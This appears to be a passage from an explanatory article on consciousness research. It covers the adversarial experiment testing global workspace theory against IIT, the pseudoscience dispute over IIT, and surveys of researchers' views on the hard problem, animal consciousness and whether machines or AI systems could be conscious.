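Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) did both in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Proponents of the two theories agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure, and researchers who were committed to neither theory ran the experiment. The 256 participants saw clear images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The team recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, with magnetic sensors outside the head or, in epilepsy patients, with electrodes already implanted in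 the brain.

| | Global workspace prediction | IIT prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the image | The prefrontal cortex has it | The back of the cortex has it, and the front adds nothing | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly registered which way a face was turned. Adding the front did not improve accuracy. |
| How long the activity lasts | Brief prefrontal bursts when the image appears and when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the image is visible | None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes followed the duration of the image. |
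| Which areas synchronise | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Higher and lower visual areas, throughout | The planned measure supported neither theory. An exploratory one found the brief prefrontal link, but no sustained link at the back. |

The missing second burst is the most serious problem for global workspace theory. When the image disappears, the person's experience changes, so the workspace should update. Insensitive equipment probably doesn't explain the missing burst, because the same prefrontal areas responded strongly when images appeared, and other areas responded when they disappeared. The missing synchrony also counts against IIT, but less decisively, because only 12 electrodes were in the lowest visual areas.

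The results also affect some theories that weren't being tested. Higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of an experience have the same difficulty with the direction of a face. This difficulty doesn't arise for versions in which the prefrontal cortex only makes content held elsewhere conscious.

Participants could see every image clearly, so the experiment didn't compare conscious with unconscious perception. Ferrante and colleagues accept that critics may say they tracked image processing rather than consciousness. They answer that a mechanism necessary for consciousness should show up when someone is clearly conscious of something, so its absence is still a problem for the theory.

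A bigger limitation is that the team tested where and when each theory's proponents expect brain activity, because the theory's mathematical or computational core is hard to test directly. A theorist can revise the anatomy and keep the core. Dehaene already calls equating the workspace with the prefrontal cortex a common error. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper, proponents of global workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

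Ferrante and colleagues declared no winner. According to Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who came up with this kind of collaboration, had told the team not to expect the results to change anyone's mind. The next round will use animals, in which researchers can record from individual neurons, something rarely possible in people. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on non-human primates and mice.

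### Is IIT scientific?

In September 2023, before the experiment's results appeared in a journal, critics of IIT published an open letter against it. More than 100 academics have joined in calling the theory pseudoscience. Two of their objections, as reported by the New York Times (2025), were that even plants might be slightly conscious if any system that integrates information is conscious, and that the experiment had not tested the fundamental parts of the theory. Lau, who helped write the letter, had also helped write the 2018 survey that attributed IIT's popularity to media coverage.

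The second objection has some force, since Ferrante and colleagues tested the predicted anatomy rather than the mathematics. Nobody has calculated Φ for a real physical system, and researchers use substitutes. The first objection is a weaker reason to call the theory pseudoscience, because a theory can have a strange consequence and still be testable.

IIT's defenders can also point to a method the theory inspired, in which researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the brain's electrical response is. The response is complex in people who are awake or dreaming and simple in deep sleep, so the method can help detect consciousness in someone who can't respond. These results are useful evidence about how complexity relates to consciousness, but they don't show that consciousness is identical to a structure of causes and effects.

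The critics made their case at greater length in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. Giulio Tononi, who created IIT, and his colleagues replied that the original letter had "much fervor and little fact". In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the accusation and looked for lessons for the field.

### A newer poll

For *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) polled people at the July 2025 ASSC meeting in Crete, about two months after Ferrante and colleagues published their results. Of 775 registered participants, 153 responded. Respondents were asked which theories they found "most promising" and could choose as many as they liked.

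| Theory | Promising, 2018–19 (Francken and colleagues) | Most promising, 2025 (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers) |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | 58.0% | 46% |
| Predictive processing | 61.3% | 32% |
| IIT | 44.9% | 26% |
| Higher-order | 53.8% | 23% |
| Recurrent processing | 39.2% | 19% |
| Quantum theories | 14.3% | 10% |

Every figure is lower, but "most promising" is a stricter standard than "promising", and the 2025 list had more options, including biological theories, which 31% chose. The drop therefore doesn't show that researchers lost faith in all six theories. The stricter wording could also explain why predictive processing lost first place, since many people may think it useful but not the best theory of consciousness. IIT leads higher-order theories by only five people.

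No earlier poll included the same question, so nobody can tell whether the experiment or the pseudoscience dispute changed opinions. Whatever respondents meant by "promising", most were reluctant to rely on theories in practice. When asked to choose the best guides to infant consciousness, with several answers allowed, 61% of the ASSC group chose neural markers, 60% chose behavioural markers and 25% chose theories of consciousness.

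## The hard problem, animals and machines

Besides theories, Francken and colleagues asked what a finished science of consciousness could explain, and which animals and machines might have experiences.

### Would a complete explanation leave something out?

Most respondents (67.5%) thought that something about consciousness would be left out even after science had explained all functional and behavioural properties. Francken and colleagues call this question the standard way of asking whether there is a hard problem. Almost as many respondents (67.3%) thought that we could have a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness, which seems to conflict with the first result.

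If the same people answered both questions, the two majorities must overlap. Since 32.5% did not say yes to the first question and 32.7% did not say yes to the second, at least

100 − 32.5 − 32.7 = 34.8%

said yes to both. The true figure is probably higher. The two sets of answers correlated at only −0.221, and if that also held for the yes answers alone, about 41% said yes to both.

These respondents weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, because a biophysical explanation can include more than functions and behaviour. A functional account of pain describes what causes it and what it makes people do, such as pulling a hand off a hot stove. If how pain feels depends on the particular cells and chemistry involved, a functional account would leave out the feeling, but a biophysical one might include it. Supporters of IIT have a similar reason to answer yes to both questions, because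 their theory equates experience with physical structure, not function.

Francken and colleagues also warn that the explanatory gap question can be read in three ways. Respondents may have taken it to be about the hard problem, as intended. They may instead have taken it to be about whether consciousness is just a matter of turning inputs into outputs, which any suitable material could do. Or they may have taken it to be about whether consciousness has a function or is a side effect that does nothing. A committed materialist could answer yes on the second reading, so the 67.5% can't be taken as the share who believe in the hard problem.

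A question about physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical, would have helped here, but Francken's survey omitted it. David Bourget and David Chalmers did ask philosophers about physicalism in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52% of 1,733 philosophers accepted or leaned towards it, and 32% rejected or leaned against it. Philosophers made up less than a quarter of Francken's sample, so those figures can't replace the missing answers.

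### Zombies, Mary and evolution

A philosophical zombie, physically identical to a person but without experiences, would say "ouch" after stubbing its toe but feel nothing. Some philosophers argue that if zombies are even possible, the physical facts don't determine the facts about experience, so physicalism is false.

Asked whether zombies are possible under the actual laws of physics, 33.9% of respondents said yes. The philosophers' argument relies on a weaker kind of possibility. A dualist who thinks that nature reliably ties experiences to certain brain states could answer no, because a zombie might then require a world with different laws, so the 33.9% is not a count of dualists. Respondents also disagreed more about zombies than about any other general question on the five-point scale (standard deviation 1.36).

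Fernandez and colleagues take the 33.9% as a sign that society might one day wrongly believe that AI systems are conscious, but the figure has no bearing on that scenario. Zombies are by definition physically identical to people, unlike computers that talk like people, so someone can think that zombies are impossible and still expect computers to talk about feelings they don't have.

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist named Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. Francken and colleagues asked whether she learns something new when she goes outside and sees colours for the first time. Of the respondents, 89.6% said yes, which made this the only general question to reach consensus. The survey described Mary as knowing "everything about colour vision", which taken literally leaves her nothing to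 learn. Francken and colleagues think respondents knew the story well enough to understand "everything" as all the physical facts.

Jackson used Mary to argue that physicalism is false, because if she knew all the physical facts and still learned a fact, some facts aren't physical. Most respondents don't seem to have drawn that conclusion. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 56.9% said both that Mary learns something and that a complete biophysical explanation is possible. Physicalists can hold both views by saying that Mary gains an ability, such as being able to imagine red, or a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew.

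Answers about Mary and about zombies were almost unrelated (the correlation was 0.046), which is more surprising because philosophers use both stories to attack the same view. Part of the reason may be that nearly everyone agreed about Mary, which left little variation to correlate with other answers.

A majority (71.5%) also thought that consciousness evolved because it fulfils an adaptive function. These respondents were somewhat less likely to believe that zombies are possible (−0.220). This makes sense, because if a zombie could find food and escape predators exactly as well as its conscious twin, it is hard to explain what natural selection could have favoured in consciousness.

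### Babies, fish and worms

Almost all respondents thought that other people are conscious. For babies, 79.9% said yes, a lower share than for monkeys, dogs and octopuses and only slightly higher than for bats. Some of the doubt may arise because "baby" can mean either a newborn or a child about to walk.

The yes share was 61.5% for fish and 26.2% for worms. Francken and colleagues describe this as the clearest boundary in the list, but caution that it may exist only because they didn't ask about insects. They cite the PhilPapers Survey, which asked philosophers which groups have at least some conscious members. In that survey, 65.3% chose fish, 34.5% flies and 24.2% worms. Francken and colleagues say that the result for flies makes the boundary less distinct, but the effect is small. The philosophers' figures drop by 31 points between fish and flies and by only 10 between flies and worms.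 If the ASSC respondents had answered in the same way, most of the gap would have remained, with insects closer to worms than to fish.

The paper also concludes from these answers that respondents see consciousness as "a gradual phenomenon in the animal kingdom". The answers can't show this, because the question measured how sure respondents were that an animal is conscious, not how conscious they thought it was. Respondents who all believed consciousness to be all or nothing could have given the same answers if they were less sure about fish than about dogs, and less sure again about worms.

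### What two-thirds said about machines

In the survey, 67.1% of respondents said that machines could have consciousness, with a mean response of 2.29. Francken and colleagues introduce the question as whether machines "could have" consciousness, but then report that two-thirds believe this "is or will be the case". Dreksler and colleagues describe it as a question about current or future machines, such as robots. The difference matters because someone who thinks conscious machines are possible but will never be built would agree that machines could have consciousness and deny that they do or will.

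On any of these descriptions, a yes doesn't mean that any machine in 2018 was conscious, let alone that today's AI systems are. It also doesn't indicate how likely a conscious machine is, how soon one might exist, or what sort of machine the respondent had in mind. Someone who thinks that only a robot with artificial living cells could feel anything, and that no computer program ever will, could honestly answer yes.

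Most respondents who said yes to conscious machines chose "probably yes" rather than "definitely yes". The published mean, standard deviation and yes share imply that about half of all respondents said "probably yes" and fewer than one in five said "definitely yes". On the explanatory gap question, which had almost the same yes share, about three in ten said "definitely yes". The same calculation shows that at most about 15% said no to conscious machines, and those who said neither yes nor no were neutral.

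Respondents who believed in a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness tended to be more open to conscious machines, but the correlation was weak (0.281), accounting for only about 8% of the variation in the ranked answers. If physical processes fully account for consciousness, engineers might be able to reproduce them. But a physicalist may think that the relevant processes occur only in living tissue.

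Respondents' views on machine consciousness had only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation with their answers to the explanatory gap question (−0.122), though a sample of 166 doesn't rule out a modest link. It is easy to believe both in the hard problem and that machines could be conscious, because if nobody can explain why brains produce experience, it is hard to be confident that computers can't. Chalmers, who named the hard problem, holds both views. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) quotes an estimate he made in 2023. He thought it reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that sophisticated AI systems with the main proposed ingredients of consciousness would exist within a decade, and at least a 50% chance that such systems would be conscious. Together these imply at least a 25% chance of conscious AI within a decade.

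### How other groups answered

Other surveys have separated some of the questions that Francken and colleagues combined. Dreksler and colleagues polled AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They also summarise the PhilPapers results on AI and a 2025 survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad on digital minds (computer systems with subjective experience).

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
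|---|---|---|---|
| Francken and colleagues, 2018–19 | 166 ASSC attendees who study consciousness | Could machines have consciousness? | 67.1% yes |
| PhilPapers, 2020 | Philosophers | Are current AI systems conscious? | 3% yes or leaning yes, 82% no or leaning no |
| PhilPapers, 2020 | Philosophers | Could future AI systems be conscious? | 39% yes or leaning yes, 27% no or leaning no |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | 582 AI researchers | How likely is it that an AI system with subjective experience exists by a given date? | Median 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034, 70% for 2100 |
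| Caviola and Saad, 2025 | 67 specialists in digital minds, AI, forecasting, philosophy or cognitive science | How likely are digital minds in principle, and by a given date? | Median 90% in principle, 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 65% by 2100 |

Many more of the philosophers accepted conscious AI in future than at present, and citing Francken's 67.1% as a verdict on existing systems ignores that difference. The philosophers were also more sceptical about the future than the ASSC respondents. More of them declined to take a side, and more answered no or leaned that way (27%, against at most about 15% at the ASSC). The wording may account for some of the gap, because "machines" covers more than "AI systems". People who go to consciousness conferences may also be more open to the idea.

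Francken's 67.1% is a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with Dreksler's 70%, which is the median probability AI researchers gave to an AI system with subjective experience existing by 2100. *AI and Consciousness* mistakenly cites Dreksler's survey as showing that 25% of AI researchers expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. The median researcher gave it only a 25% chance within ten years, and so did not expect it by then.

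Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. The average probability for 2100 was 61%, with a standard deviation of 34 points. When asked separately about the chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience, the median researcher said 10%, but the average was 29% because some thought it much more likely. When Dreksler and colleagues asked other respondents to name a year for a given probability, the median year for a 90% chance was 2100, a higher probability than the 70% given for the same date in the other version. These respondents couldn't answer "never", which may have made their forecasts earlier.

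Only 6.2% of the researchers who received Dreksler's invitation are in the sample. But the invitation didn't reveal that the survey was about subjective experience, and respondents were paid the equivalent of $50, so people with strong views on conscious AI are less likely to be over-represented than in a survey advertised as being about consciousness. Another limitation is that knowing how AI works may not help much with questions about conscious AI. The American adults gave medians of 5% for 2024, 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, and their forecasts didn't differ significantly overall from the researchers' forecasts.

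Caviola and Saad's survey comes closest to separating two questions that Francken and colleagues combined, whether machine consciousness is possible in principle and whether it will actually happen. Their respondents gave digital minds a 90% chance of being possible in principle, but only a 65% chance of existing by 2100. Someone who holds both views could be unsure how to answer a question about whether machines "could" be conscious. Their sample was the smallest and probably the least typical. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola says that the survey took over an hour and may have suffered from selection bias. People who consider digital minds a fantasy are unlikely to spend that long answering questions about them.

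### The case against conscious silicon

Anil Seth, who helped design Francken's survey, has since become a prominent sceptic about conscious AI. In a 2023 passage that Long and colleagues quote, he wrote that conscious AI was far away and might be impossible, but that it would be "unwise to dismiss the possibility altogether". In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he questions whether computation is enough for consciousness. Biological naturalists think consciousness depends on features of living things. They mainly argue against computational functionalism, the hypothesis that running the right computations is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the hardware.

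The estimated chance that an AI system is conscious depends heavily on that hypothesis. Long and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks computational functionalism has a 30% to 50% chance of being true and that, if it is true, a particular AI system has a 30% to 50% chance of being conscious. If the system can't be conscious unless computational functionalism is true, its overall chance is between 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Someone as doubtful about the hypothesis as Seth would give a much lower figure, even if the system had everything that computational theories require.

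In 2026 Seth went further in an article in *Nature* with Ned Block and Giulio Tononi. According to Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, they conclude that silicon-based AI "is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it gets, and that researchers should by default treat AI as not conscious. They argue that intelligence and consciousness are different things, that computational functionalism is doubtful, and that, according to some theories, consciousness depends on what a system is made of. They also worry that concern for AI could draw attention away from the welfare of people and animals.

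This conclusion is compatible with the majority view in the survey, since silicon computers are only one kind of machine. But few of the people Seth had helped to poll rejected the idea of conscious machines, so they clearly didn't share the default that he, Block and Tononi recommend.

Stephen Fleming, the higher-order theorist, replied on his blog on 1 December 2026, mainly to the first argument. He objects that Seth and his coauthors define intelligence as "doing, or performing functions". He argues that anything a researcher can measure in an AI system then counts as intelligence, so no experiment could count as evidence of consciousness. Yet research on human consciousness has advanced by studying functions, such as making information widely available in the brain or monitoring one's own mental states. Fleming thinks experiments should settle whether these functions need biology. He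 adds that if researchers discovered a crucial biological function, engineers might be able to reproduce it in silicon.

Fleming's objection is a good reason not to use the distinction between intelligence and consciousness to rule out conscious AI, but it doesn't undermine the distinction itself. He partly accepts the distinction, agreeing that fluent language tempts people to see a mind in a chatbot when they see none in AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He answers the other two arguments in less detail. If consciousness does depend on what a system is made of, an AI could perform every function on Fleming's list without feeling anything.

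The same disagreement appears when researchers try to quantify the chance that today's AI systems are conscious. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), including Seth, sort theories by the proposed basis of consciousness: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the living organism, or the organism together with its environment. They then weight the evidence about a system at each level by a person's confidence in that level. For current language models, their illustrative results run from below 1% to about 80%. This range shows how much the result depends on the starting assumptions, and they stress that it isn't an estimate of the real probability. In their examples, the choice of level matters as much as the interpretation of the evidence about the models.
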